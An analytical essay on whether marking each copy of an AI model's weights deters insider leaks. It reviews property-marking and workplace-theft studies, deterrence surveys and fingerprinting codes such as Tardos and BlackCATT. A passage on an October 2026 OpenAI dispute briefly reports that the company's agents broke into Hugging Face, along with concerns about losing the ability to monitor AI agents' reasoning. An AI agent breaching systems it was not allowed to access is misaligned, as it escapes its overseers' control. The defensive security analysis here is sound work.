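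Laycock then tested marking under nearly ideal conditions, reasoning that if it failed there it would fail anywhere. She chose three villages in a fairly isolated Welsh valley, with 2,234 homes in total. In November 1983, after a letter from the chief constable and coverage on local television, police officers went door to door with free marking pens and stickers. They returned a week later to see who had used them, and found that 72 per cent of households were displaying the sticker.

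Reported burglaries fell from 128 in the year before the launch to 74 in the year after. Burglaries of participating homes fell from 91 to 35, while those of other homes went from 37 to 39, so burglars did not seem to have moved on to the neighbours. However, the study had no comparison area outside the valley, and households chose whether to take part.

The marks themselves contributed almost nothing to this result. Owners reported having marked only two televisions and two hi-fi units among the goods stolen from participants after the launch. The police returned no property because of a mark, and they had no evidence that marking had helped them solve any of the 21 burglaries they cleared up.

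A burglar could not have known this, and in two of the villages the threat of a marked television may have worked as intended. Participants there had markable goods stolen in ten burglaries before the scheme and in none afterwards, while other kinds of burglary hardly changed. In the third village, a council estate with far more crime, thefts of cash from coin-operated gas and electricity meters also fell, from 30 to 9 among participants, although nobody had marked the coins. Laycock thought burglars took the sticker as a sign that the residents were alert, and that any convincing "burglar beware" label might have worked as well there. She also suspected that some householders had been stealing from their own meters and found it harder to keep reporting burglaries once the police had enrolled them in a prevention scheme.

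The police called at nearly every door in the valley, almost certainly including those of local burglars, and Laycock believed this helped. A developer who tells each recipient in person about the mark would be doing the same, but would also know exactly who needs to hear it.

### Larger trials and fading effects

Two randomised trials in Denmark tested the stickers more strictly. The first, described in the Danish Ministry of Justice's *Burglary prevention* (2018), covered about 6,600 houses in Aarhus burgled in the past few years. Researchers offered a free marking kit to a random group and told the rest nothing. Over the next 15 and a half months, burglars broke into 4.7 per cent of the homes offered a kit and 6.2 per cent of the others. The difference came mainly from the early months, and later the two groups faced the same risk. Homes that were offered a kit but displayed no sticker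 also had fewer burglaries than homes that were not offered one, so the offer may simply have reminded people to lock their doors.

The second trial was nearly twice as large, with 12,000 houses in North Zealand, and included a group that received only a letter of advice. The letter had no effect, and the offer of a kit had no clear effect. Burglars broke into 4.6 per cent of the homes offered a kit, against 4.9 per cent of the homes that were not contacted. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, an American catalogue of policing studies, rates the trial as very rigorous and its result as no evidence of an effect.

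Only 29 per cent of the households offered a kit put up the stickers, so the trial was a weak test of the stickers' effect. The rate among households that put them up was 3.7 per cent, but the difference from the other homes was not quite statistically significant. People who put up stickers as instructed may also be more careful about securing their windows.

According to the Danish Ministry of Justice's *Burglary prevention* (2022), the marks were of extremely little use to the police. Very few of the goods they seized were marked, few owners had entered their code in the database, and the police solved few burglaries anyway. A developer could avoid the first two problems by marking every copy of the weights and recording who received each one.

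Chainey's 2022 evaluation in West Bromwich, an English town, shows most clearly how an effect can fade. In May and June 2018 police handed out 345 kits in a neighbourhood of 1,120 homes and put up street signs. Over the first six months burglary fell by 82 per cent compared with three similar areas. The numbers were small, however. The neighbourhood had five burglaries, down from 25 in the previous six months, while burglaries in the surrounding streets rose from 25 to 31. Burglary rose again over the next six months and was back at its former level a year after the launch. The signs and stickers were still up in 2019. CEBCP's *Micro Places* rates the study as moderately rigorous and its effects as mixed.

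One likely explanation is that burglars learned to disregard the signs because the police charged very few people with burglary in the area. Anyone who had broken into a marked house, or knew someone who had, could see that charges rarely followed. The officers' visits may also have frightened burglars off for a while, regardless of what the kits contained. In either case, leaving the signs up was not enough to keep deterring burglars.

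### The mark or the publicity

Publicity can affect theft even when property is not marked. Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012), in *‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’*, put signs with pictures of watching eyes above bicycle racks at three places on a university campus. Over the following year, thefts fell by 62 per cent at those places and rose by 65 per cent on the rest of the campus. The signs did not make stolen bicycles easier to trace, and thieves seem to have gone elsewhere.

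Police forces often combine marking with heavy publicity, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Hodgson, Wade and Stewart, in *Public Confidence and Crime Reduction*, examined a campaign by West Mercia Police in England that used prominent signs together with SmartWater, a traceable liquid for marking valuables. Burglary was about 10 to 50 per cent lower where the campaign ran. Hodgson and colleagues did not attribute the reduction to the campaign, because the police had not chosen the places at random and there were too few burglaries to support that conclusion.

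Interviews with offenders add little evidence. The University of Leicester's press release *Watermark Leaves Criminals High and Dry* (2008) reported a study by the criminologist Martin Gill in which 74 per cent of more than 100 offenders said that a SmartWater sign would put them off breaking into a building. They rated it above alarms, cameras and guards. The Swedish research that Laycock reviewed included interviews with very few burglars, most of whom said they would take little notice of a marking sign. Offenders can give either answer without consequence, and the Danish trials, which counted burglaries, found much smaller effects than Gill's figures suggest.

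The evidence on property marking is therefore mostly about warnings. It suggests that a well-publicised warning can deter for some months even when it adds almost no real risk of being caught. The DNA studies concern a trace that police could and did use to identify people. They found a larger deterrent effect, and the research is better.

### From burglaries to a single leak

The Danish men knew they could be traced because each had given a DNA sample. A developer can give recipients the same knowledge by telling each one that their copy is unique, and perhaps by having them sign for it. But a mark is a less secure way to trace someone than DNA. People shed skin cells constantly and would have to plan carefully to leave none behind, whereas an engineer with a copy of the weights can spend weeks trying to remove the mark before publishing them.

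The Danish elasticity can't be applied directly to leaks of model weights, because it comes from a rise in detection of only about 12 per cent. In the earlier invented example, marking raised the chance of identification by 300 per cent, so an elasticity of −2.7 would imply an impossible fall in leaks of more than 800 per cent. Nobody has measured how people respond to such a large change. Identification is also only the first link in Nagin's chain of probabilities, while the Danish study counted offenders whom police had charged and courts had convicted.

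Burglars usually offend repeatedly, so a burglar can test a warning by ignoring it once, as some people in West Bromwich presumably did. An insider who publishes the weights has no second attempt to apply what he learned from the first. Deterrence might therefore fade more slowly among insiders than it did in the burglary trials, as long as no leak occurs. But if the developer failed to trace one leak, every other recipient would learn that the mark doesn't work, much as a burglar's friends learn from one unpunished burglary.

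A DNA register is useful even when it deters nobody, because catching a burglar prevents the burglaries he would have committed next. But a leaker may have nothing more to leak, and the developer may have dismissed him anyway. In that case, nearly all the value of marking the weights has to come from deterring the first leak. The DNA studies did not measure deterrence of first offences, because everyone in them had already been charged with or convicted of a crime.

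Insiders could also switch targets, as the bicycle thieves did when they moved to other racks. Someone afraid to publish their own marked copy could take a colleague's or look for the unmarked original. If one copy is left unmarked, marking the rest might mainly change which copy gets stolen.

A fall of 42 per cent also helps an AI developer less than a police force. Such a fall in burglary spares 42 of every 100 households that would have been burgled, whereas a single leak is enough to expose a model's weights. If ten insiders each independently have a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is a little under 10 per cent. If marking deters them as strongly as registration deterred the Danish men in their first year, that chance falls to a little under 6 per cent.

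## Whether the finding holds for employees and contractors

The second premise is that certainty of being caught also deters insiders at AI developers. Engineers at an AI company differ from the men in the Danish DNA study in schooling and criminal record, and they work for the organisation they would harm. Their employer can dismiss them without going to court, so a penalty can follow within days of identification. Engineers also understand computer controls far better than most burglars understand DNA testing, and may expect to get round those controls.

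Two field studies measured what employees did when their employer became more or less likely to notice dishonesty. There are more studies of information security, which is closer to the topic of weight leaks, but nearly all of them rely only on employees' self-reports.

### Restaurant staff and the weekly theft report

In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters, which managers rarely see. In the most common method in the data, a customer pays for a drink, and the waiter then transfers it in the computer system to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same drink. The waiter reprints the first bill without the drink and pockets the difference. The software searched sales records for such patterns and sent the manager a weekly report naming the waiters responsible. Like a per-recipient mark,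 it identified the person responsible afterwards but did not block the act itself.

When each restaurant received the software depended on when the vendor's installation team could reach it, not on how much its staff stole, so Pierce and colleagues could compare restaurants that had the software with restaurants still waiting for it. The vendor also ran the software on old sales records, which revealed thefts from before the installation that managers had never seen.

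Identifiable theft fell by 22 per cent, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, although not every restaurant had data for a third month. As a check, Pierce and colleagues assigned the restaurants random installation dates 60 times. At most two of the 60 assignments produced a significant effect on any outcome.

Most of the change came from existing staff. Theft fell by 5 to 6 cents per hour worked, both across everyone at a restaurant and among the same individuals before and after the installation. Managers seldom dismissed the people in the reports, because training replacements was expensive and accusations caused resentment. Most seem to have told staff about the software instead. Of the 22,150 waiters and bartenders, the 4,034 with earlier thefts on record were more likely than others to leave after the installation.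 But they were no more likely to leave in the two weeks after a reported theft, which suggests that they resigned, perhaps to work where stealing was easier.

This is good evidence that ordinary employees steal less when their employer can identify them, even if dismissal is rare. The size of the overall reduction is less clear. The software reported only blatant cases, and waiters may have switched to taking food from the storeroom, which the sales records would not show. But revenue rose by about 7 per cent, far more than the reported thefts could explain. Waiters may have stopped a great deal of hidden theft, or worked harder for tips to replace the lost income. The weekly rankings of waiters' performance that the restaurants began receiving at the same time may also have contributed. Bartenders were not ranked but increased their sales too, so the rankings probably do not explain the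 whole rise.

Reported theft in the restaurants fell by 22 per cent, but the 78 per cent that continued matters just as much to an AI developer. In the earlier example of ten insiders, the same reduction would lower the yearly chance of at least one leak from a little under 10 per cent to about 7.5 per cent. A developer would presumably punish a leaker more reliably than restaurant managers punished waiters, and might achieve a larger reduction. But an insider who publishes the weights cannot adjust to a new risk from one theft to the next, as waiters and burglars can.

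### The call centre

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, ran an experiment at an American telemarketing company whose employees phoned potential donors for a non-profit organisation. An employee could cheat by reporting a donation that nobody had promised. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* gives the number of employees as 768.

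Employers tend to check more where they already suspect cheating, which is a problem for most research on monitoring. The experimenters avoided it by varying how closely the company checked. Economists often assume that employees are "rational cheaters", who cheat whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. A significant fraction behaved that way and cheated more when checks became rarer, but many others did not.

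An employee whose behavior doesn't change with the level of checking may be honest without supervision or may cheat whatever the risk. A mark can therefore deter only someone who is tempted to leak and also weighs the risk. Since a single leak is enough to expose the weights, their security depends on the most determined person with access.

Both studies support the claim that a higher chance of being caught deters employees, but neither varied the penalty, so they don't show whether greater certainty deters employees more than harsher penalties would.

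### When surveys favour severity

Some research on information security contradicts the finding that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, a table of 53 publications from 2000 to 2022, includes a 2009 survey by D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta about the misuse of company computer systems. Employees who knew about monitoring expected punishment to be more likely and more severe. According to the table, it was expected severity that was associated with weaker intentions to misuse the systems. *Do it or else*, a study of an organisation with a robust security programme, likewise found that perceived severity affected employees' intentions to follow the rules, while perceived certainty did not.

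This is a minority result even among surveys. If it were the usual one, a developer might do better to threaten leakers with heavier penalties than to mark its files. Nine entries in the table give certainty the advantage, and about four give it to severity. Kuo and colleagues, for example, found that nurses were less inclined to break privacy rules for electronic medical records when they expected detection and punishment, but the severity of the punishment made no significant difference. In two papers by Herath and Rao, employees who expected harsher punishment were less willing to comply. Several other studies found no effect of either certainty or severity. A 2019 meta-analysis by Cram and colleagues found medium-sized effects for both.

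Trang and Brendel (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, combined 35 studies with 10,547 observations. Certainty, severity and swiftness were all associated with better compliance, and formal and informal sanctions had similar effects. Sanctions predicted behaviour better where the act was malicious. This is only limited encouragement for a developer worried about leaks, because Trang and Brendel classed only one study as fully malicious and had to combine it with partly malicious cases such as unauthorised access. They also found stronger effects in countries where people more readily accept unequal power, which do not include the United States. An earlier comparison by Hovav and D'Arcy conflicts with this pattern, because formal sanctions generally had more effect on Americans than on Koreans.

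### What people say they would do

These surveys are a poor guide to behaviour. Of the 53 publications in the table, 49 rely entirely on what people report about themselves. Many describe an imaginary employee who breaks a rule and ask respondents how likely they would be to do the same. People may be more candid about a fictional case than about their own misconduct, but they risk nothing by answering and gain nothing by breaking the imaginary rule.

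The same person usually rates both the risk of punishment and their own intention to comply on one questionnaire. Someone who would never break the rule may describe the penalty as terrible because they disapprove of the act, and the survey will show a link between severity and compliance that the threat did not cause. A survey can also miss a real effect of certainty. If nearly everyone in a closely monitored company expects that they would be caught, their answers about certainty will hardly differ, so those answers cannot explain why some people intend to comply and others do not. This may be why *Do it or else* found no effect of certainty.

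Researchers sometimes confuse the severity of punishment with its certainty when they write survey questions. Trang and Brendel quote the statement "I would probably be sanctioned" as an example of how researchers measure severity, but it is about certainty. One of their examples for certainty is about whether the company properly monitors computer use, not whether the respondent would be caught.

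Trang and Brendel found no meaningful difference between studies that used hypothetical scenarios and studies that asked about people's own conduct. This offers limited reassurance, because studies of people's own conduct usually rely on self-reports. The meta-analysis also excluded experimental effects, which would have been better evidence of causation. Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) argue that researchers in this field should directly examine the basic assumptions of deterrence theory, since these may determine where the theory applies.

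The surveys therefore do not give a developer a good reason to prefer severity. By the same standard, the nine entries that favour certainty do not prove that certainty matters more. The restaurants and the call centre are better evidence, but they show only that certainty matters.

The surveys do agree with research on crime that the prospect of being caught deters little unless a penalty is likely to follow. Zoghbi-Manrique-de-Lara and Olivares-Mesa found that monitoring deterred "cyberloafing", private internet use at work, only when combined with sanctions. Li and colleagues found that neither certainty nor severity made much difference to such use, probably because employees expected no serious penalty even if caught. Leaking model weights is far more serious, and few employees would expect their employer to overlook it.

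In another survey by D'Arcy and Hovav, monitoring and security training did less to deter employees with more computer skill. Skilled people may know how rarely anyone reads the logs, or believe they can hide what they do. An engineer at an AI developer might similarly doubt that a mark in the weights would identify them, and would be better able than most people to test this.

### Whether marking would cause resentment

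Monitoring may make employees behave worse. A survey by Posey and colleagues, listed in *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, found that computer monitoring was associated with more abuse of company systems by insiders. It is unclear which caused the other, because companies with more abuse have more reason to monitor. In an experiment with hypothetical scenarios, Khansa and colleagues found that internet monitoring reduced cyberloafing but also reduced loyalty to the employer.

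Jiang, Siponen and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, followed employees over time. The effect of monitoring on cyberloafing did not last, but its side effect on citizenship behaviour towards the employer did. Citizenship behaviour means useful things that employees do without being obliged to, such as volunteering for extra work. Monitoring could thus keep reducing employees' goodwill long after its benefit had gone.

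If employees resent monitoring because it intrudes on their day, marking model weights should cause much less resentment. A mark does not record which websites an engineer visits or how long a task takes, and an honest recipient may never have reason to think about it after the first warning. Marking may still suggest distrust, unless the developer marks every copy, including those of senior executives.

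The restaurant study also suggests that identification need not harm working relations. Customers left slightly larger tips after restaurants installed the software, which would be unlikely if staff were resentful. But managers mostly avoided confronting anyone, and a developer that finds one of its marked files on a public website cannot do the same. It will want to question people and search devices and messages, which intrudes on colleagues who had nothing to do with the leak.

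Anger seems to weaken deterrence. Lowry and colleagues found that certainty, severity and swiftness did not significantly affect "reactive" computer abuse, which employees commit in response to how their employer has treated them. Xu and colleagues found that angry employees were more likely to misuse computers. A clumsy investigation could make an employee stop caring about a risk they would otherwise have weighed.

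### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how an investigation can affect people other than its targets, though the two sides agree on little else. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

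According to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, OpenAI said on 1 October that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said that it forgives good-faith mistakes. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not explain more specifically what the researchers had done.

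The researchers give a different account. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but had not specified what he had said or when. He added that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

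In an open letter of 8 October, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source of a news article about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. They wrote that Wang had once clicked on a sensitive email by accident and had told an executive about it.

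OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. None of the allegations concerns model weights, and a per-recipient mark would not have changed the case.

The letter also claims that the way OpenAI announced the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". This is the impression of three people with a grievance, and OpenAI says it still encourages open debate and close work with outside safety organisations. But the fear could be real even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Employees who see colleagues dismissed without learning exactly what they did cannot tell which conduct to avoid, so the safest course is to have no contact with outside organisations, including those they are supposed to work with.

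There is some evidence that punishing employees also affects colleagues who were not punished. Hensel and Kacprzak used company records, not questionnaires, to study the effects of an employer punishing people for cyberloafing. The punishment also affected unpunished colleagues' behaviour, and the effect lasted until the data ended three months later, but the study had no control group. If the finding is right, a developer that punishes a leaker can expect other employees to notice, but what they learn depends on how clearly they understand the offence.

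Marking has an advantage here because its rule is easy to state. A developer could tell staff that recipients must not pass on the file, and that the mark cannot detect a conversation with an evaluator or a complaint to a regulator. Justifying a dismissal after a leak would be harder. If the developer showed colleagues how the mark identified the leaker, the dismissal would look fair, but they might also learn how to remove the mark from their own copies. If it kept the evidence secret, it would be asking staff for the same trust that OpenAI is asking for now.

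### People with a career elsewhere

The evidence on contractors is thinner still. The surveys of employees suggest that weaker ties to a company could either weaken or strengthen deterrence. D'Arcy and Hovav found that monitoring and training had less influence on employees who spent more working days away from the office, and D'Arcy and Devaraj found that these employees were more inclined to misuse company technology. But Liu and colleagues found that expecting punishment had a stronger effect on employees with little commitment to their employer, perhaps because committed employees follow the rules anyway.

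Deterrence might matter more for a contractor with little attachment to the developer than for a loyal employee, while also being harder to achieve. The contractor loses little if dismissed near the end of a contract, and may have no shares to forfeit and few friends at the company whose opinion matters. Guo and Yuan found that people's own disapproval and that of their workgroup deterred security violations, and that sanctions by the organisation had no significant effect after accounting for these. Someone who works alone from another country may have no workgroup whose disapproval could deter them. A developer can make up part of the difference in the contract, for instance by holding back a payment until the work is over, but this no longer deters the contractor once the payment is made.

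Outside researchers usually have more to lose than short-term contractors, but the loss would be to their standing in their profession. An academic's standing depends on colleagues and journals, and an evaluator's depends on whether AI companies keep granting access. Being identified as the leaker could end either career, but only if the profession condemned the leak.

The developer can also penalise the institution. If a laboratory's marked copy appears online, the developer can end the partnership even before anyone knows which staff member was responsible. This gives the laboratory a reason to restrict access and keep its own records, and colleagues a reason to object if someone proposes to leak. But it also punishes people who did nothing wrong, and a leaker who dislikes the partnership might welcome its end.

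The threat to expel an outside evaluator over a leak is not always believable either. The dismissed OpenAI researchers feared that the company would use their case as a pretext for pulling back from METR, while OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. A developer that has publicly promised independent scrutiny would find it awkward to expel an evaluator because one of its employees leaked, and critics would ask whether the leak was the real reason. The developer could more easily carry out a narrower penalty, such as withdrawing the evaluator's copy of the weights but letting its staff keep testing the model on the developer's own machines.

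## How far a marked copy can identify the person who leaked it

The third premise is that marking each copy raises the chance that the developer will identify the leaker. A mark on its own names the leaker only if four things happen, and their probabilities multiply:

P(leaker named) = P(copy surfaces) × P(mark still readable) × P(mark matches one copy) × P(copy tied to one person)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With invented values of 90, 90, 95 and 60 per cent, the mark identifies the leaker in about 46 per cent of cases. In the earlier example, marking raised the chance of identification to 80 per cent. Reaching that figure would require each of the four steps to succeed almost 95 per cent of the time.

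The first step, finding the leaked copy, depends mostly on what the leaker does with it. A published copy almost always surfaces, as copies of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu did, while a spy's copy may never surface. If a copy does surface, whether the developer can read the mark depends on where they put it.

### Marks in the numerical values

Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepMarks*, presented what they believed was the first method for putting a different mark in each user's copy of a neural network. Each recipient gets a fingerprint, which is a list of numbers. The developer also keeps a secret grid of random numbers, and multiplying the weights of a chosen layer by this grid produces another list. The developer then trains the copy a little further with two aims, which are to keep the model good at its task and to bring the second list close to the recipient's fingerprint:

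training loss = task loss + γ × (mean squared difference between f and Xw)

Here f is the fingerprint, X is the secret grid, w is the averaged weights of the layer, and γ sets how strongly training favours the mark over the task. To read the mark, the developer multiplies the leaked weights by X and compares the result with every fingerprint in its register. In the simplest version, the fingerprints are vectors at right angles to each other, so the matching one gives a high score and the rest score close to zero.

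That version can serve only as many recipients as there are numbers in a fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also describe a version in which the fingerprint's length grows only with the square root of the number of recipients. They tested their method on small networks that classify handwritten digits and tiny photographs.

Marks of this type can hold more information than marks in a model's behaviour, and *BlackCATT* describes them as more reliable. They suit leaks in which the weights become public.

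### Marks in responses to secret prompts

A developer can also train each copy to give unusual answers to certain secret prompts. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) calls each pair of prompt and answer a fingerprint. Its prompts are 16 tokens of ordinary-looking English, so that someone running a stolen copy cannot easily filter them out.

Choosing the answer is harder. Any model might give a likely answer, so it proves nothing, but teaching a model thousands of very unlikely answers damages its other abilities. Nasery and colleagues ranked the possible next tokens by probability, set aside the most likely ones, which together made up 80 per cent of the total probability, and chose at random among the next three. On average, the chosen answer had a probability of only 1.4 per cent in the original model.

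This method can put 24,576 fingerprints into one copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small Meta language model, without a significant loss on a standard set of benchmarks. Earlier methods could add a few hundred at most before the model became noticeably worse. Many of the fingerprints also survived ordinary further training. After training on a widely used set of instructions, a model with 1,024 fingerprints still gave 77 per cent of the secret answers, and one with 8,192 gave over 60 per cent.

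A large number of fingerprints is useful partly because each one may work only once. When the developer sends a secret prompt to a suspicious service, the operator may notice it and block it next time. A large number also reduces the risk of mistaking an unrelated model for the developer's own. If a model has M fingerprints, the chance that an unrelated model gives more than m of the secret answers is at most

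exp[−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²]

where k is the number of tokens from which the developer chose each answer, here three. Suppose the developer claims a model only if it gives more than half the secret answers. With 100 fingerprints, the chance of a mistaken claim is at most 0.4 per cent. With 1,000 it is less than one in a trillion trillion.

To tell recipients apart, Nasery and colleagues gave each copy a random selection of fingerprints, with each fingerprint having about a 24 per cent chance of being included. With 2,048 fingerprints in all, an unaltered leaked copy would match about 498 of the guilty recipient's fingerprints and about 121 of any other recipient's. If later training erased half the fingerprints at random, the developer would still count about 249 matches against 60, which is enough to identify the right copy.

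Nasery and colleagues tested this assignment with 2,048 copies and groups of three cooperating recipients, and nearly always identified a member of the group once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints. They left combined attacks, such as further training plus collusion, to later work. The figure of 24,576 is the number of fingerprints in one copy, not the number of recipients. Llama-3.1-8B fills roughly 16 gigabytes, while Claude's weights reportedly fill about a terabyte, so the result does not show how the method performs on a frontier model.

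Their tracing rule selects whichever copy has the most matches. Unless the developer also requires a minimum number of matches, the rule will select somebody's copy even when the leaked file has no mark.

*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) marks language models that several organisations train together. Each organisation's copy reacts to a different trigger word, derived from that organisation's digital signature. The paper reports verification rates near 100 per cent and good resistance to further training and compression. However, it assumes that recipients do not collude and do not know about the marking. The second assumption fails when a developer wants to deter leaks, because the developer has to announce the mark.

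Most of the related work is not about language models either. Zhao and colleagues compare nine methods for jointly trained models, including their own, and only two of them cover language. Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, tested an ownership mark on language models. They trained four models of seven to eight billion parameters on a set of texts and later recognised 97 to 100 per cent of those texts as ones the models had memorised. Every recipient's copy would give the same result, so success with ownership marks does not show that a mark can identify who leaked a copy.

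### Codes for tracing a leak

Collusion, in which several recipients combine their copies, weakens marks that were not designed to withstand it. Since the 1990s, mathematicians have studied codes that are, mostly for films, music and software. Shaw and Boneh (1994), in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data*, proposed marking and registering every copy so that a distributor could trace an unauthorised one to its user. They added that "this threat of detection will deter users from releasing unauthorized copies", so the deterrence argument for marking model weights is more than thirty years old.

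*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) explains fingerprinting codes with the example of a distributor who sends a film to several reviewers. The distributor gives each reviewer a different codeword and hides one letter of it in each scene. If a copy leaks, the distributor reads the letters and looks up which reviewer had that codeword. Reviewers who work together can mix scenes from their copies, but if the code is long enough, the distributor can still identify one of them. The distributor can't count on identifying more than one, because the group can always release a single member's copy unchanged.

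Codes of this kind rely on the marking assumption, which is that cooperating recipients can detect and change the mark only where their copies differ. Wherever their copies all have the same symbol, that symbol reappears in the leaked copy.

Even under this assumption, when two or more recipients cooperate, no binary code can always catch one of them and never accuse an innocent person. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) credits this finding to Shaw and Boneh, who therefore accepted a small chance of error, ε. Their codes were too long to be practical because the length grew with the fourth power of the number of cooperating recipients.

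In 2003 Gábor Tardos reduced this to the square. His code needs 100 × c² × ln(n/ε) positions, where c is the size of the largest group the code must withstand, n is the number of recipients, ε is the accepted chance of accusing anyone innocent and ln is the natural logarithm. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, proved that 23.79 can replace the 100. For 500 recipients, groups of up to three and a one-in-1,000 chance of accusing anyone innocent, Tardos's formula gives about 11,800 positions and theirs about 2,800. Doubling the number of recipients adds only about 150 positions to the shorter code, but doubling the size of the group quadruples its length.

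Nasery and colleagues fitted far more than 2,800 fingerprints into one model, so a language model may well have enough room for such a code.

### A worked example

In a Tardos code, the developer first picks a secret probability for each position. It then gives each copy a 1 at that position with that probability, and otherwise a 0. When a copy leaks, the developer reads its symbols and calculates a suspicion score for every recipient. Let q be the chance that a copy has the same symbol as the leaked file at a given position. The score then changes as follows:

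- If the recipient's symbol matches the leaked file, add √((1 − q)/q).
- If it does not match, subtract √(q/(1 − q)).

Matching a rare symbol adds more to the score than matching a common one, just as an unusual tattoo identifies a suspect better than brown hair does. These amounts are chosen so that an innocent recipient's score averages zero.

The following invented code has five positions and three recipients. Each recipient's column shows the symbol in their copy, then the change in their score.

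| Position | Chance of a 1 | Leaked file | Recipient A | Recipient B | Recipient C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 (+1) | 1 (+1) | 0 (−1) |
| 2 | 20% | 1 | 1 (+2) | 0 (−0.5) | 0 (−0.5) |
| 3 | 80% | 0 | 0 (+2) | 1 (−0.5) | 1 (−0.5) |
| 4 | 50% | 0 | 0 (+1) | 0 (+1) | 1 (−1) |
| 5 | 20% | 0 | 0 (+0.5) | 0 (+0.5) | 0 (+0.5) |
| Total | | | +6.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 |

The developer accuses only people whose score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 6, it accuses only A. But A could be innocent, because an unrelated copy has a 0.8 per cent chance of matching all five symbols (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8).

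Each innocent recipient has only a 0.8 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, but the chance that at least one of them does grows with the number of recipients. If there are five recipients and one is guilty, the chance that at least one of the other four exceeds the threshold is 1 − 0.992⁴, or about 3 per cent. With 500 recipients, it is 1 − 0.992⁴⁹⁹, or about 98 per cent. On average, about four innocent people would exceed the threshold in the larger group, so a developer who accused the first match it found would probably accuse the wrong person.

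The remedy is a longer code and a higher threshold. Laarhoven and de Weger divide the acceptable total risk of accusing anyone innocent by the number of recipients, and use the result as the limit for each innocent recipient. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues show in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that, under reasonable assumptions, the scores follow a bell curve. In that case, if a code has 1,000 positions and the developer accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of accusing anyone innocent, the threshold has to be about 112 for five recipients and about 146 for 500. A single leaker whose mark is intact would score about 637 on average, far above either threshold.

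Škorić and colleagues also separate the risk of accusing an innocent person from the risk of missing a guilty one. If a developer accepts that some leakers will escape, it can keep false accusations extremely unlikely with a code less than half as long. This makes sense for an employer, because a false accusation could end an innocent engineer's career and make colleagues distrust every later accusation.

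### The code inside a neural network

These guarantees apply to the code's symbols, which a neural network may not reproduce faithfully. BlackCATT applies a Tardos code to networks that classify images. Every participant's copy uses the same 250 secret images but gives them its own set of labels. The investigator shows the images to a suspect model one at a time, and each participant's suspicion score rises or falls until one score crosses the threshold.

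The marking assumption sometimes fails here, because a network made from several copies may give a secret image a label that none of those copies would have given it. BlackCATT measures how often this happens and trains the copies to make it rarer. With that training, the method traced groups of cooperating participants much more often than ordinary marking did.

With the limit on false accusations set at one in a million, the tests produced none, but there were far too few experiments to confirm so low a rate. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a limit of 10 per cent. The method never accused an innocent participant when only one had leaked, but it did so in 1 to 4 per cent of cases when five had cooperated. When run on 250 models that nobody had stolen, it accused a participant in 8.4 per cent of cases.

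All of these rates are below the limit, but errors in a network can be less random than errors in a code. The rates are calculated on the assumption that an innocent person's symbols match the leaked file only by chance. If networks tend to label a certain secret image "cat", anyone who was assigned "cat" for that image will look more suspicious whenever a model with that tendency is tested. BlackCATT reports that, under a different setting of the code, false accusations sometimes fell repeatedly on specific participants. A developer should therefore test its marks on many unrelated models before relying on a calculated error rate.

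BlackCATT tested small image models with 20 to 60 participants. It notes that models which generate text or images would need an additional mechanism. It also found that tracing could fail when an early version of a model was checked with secret images refined for a later one. An AI developer whose staff handle many versions during training would have to keep a separate record for each version.

### From the copy to the person

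Even if the mark matches one copy beyond reasonable doubt, the developer still has to connect that copy to a person. Laarhoven and de Weger's mathematical model does not cover this step, because a "user" in the model is simply one marked copy.

Marking each export from a shared server identifies the engineer who leaked a copy only if staff cannot get the weights any other way. An engineer who can read the weights from memory or a backup may get an unmarked copy.

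If someone uses stolen credentials to export the weights from a colleague's account, the system marks the copy with the colleague's name. The access log names the colleague too, but it does not independently confirm the mark, because both records are based on whose account was used. To correct the error, an investigator needs evidence from another source, such as door records, camera footage or the approval of a second employee who spoke to the person requesting the export.

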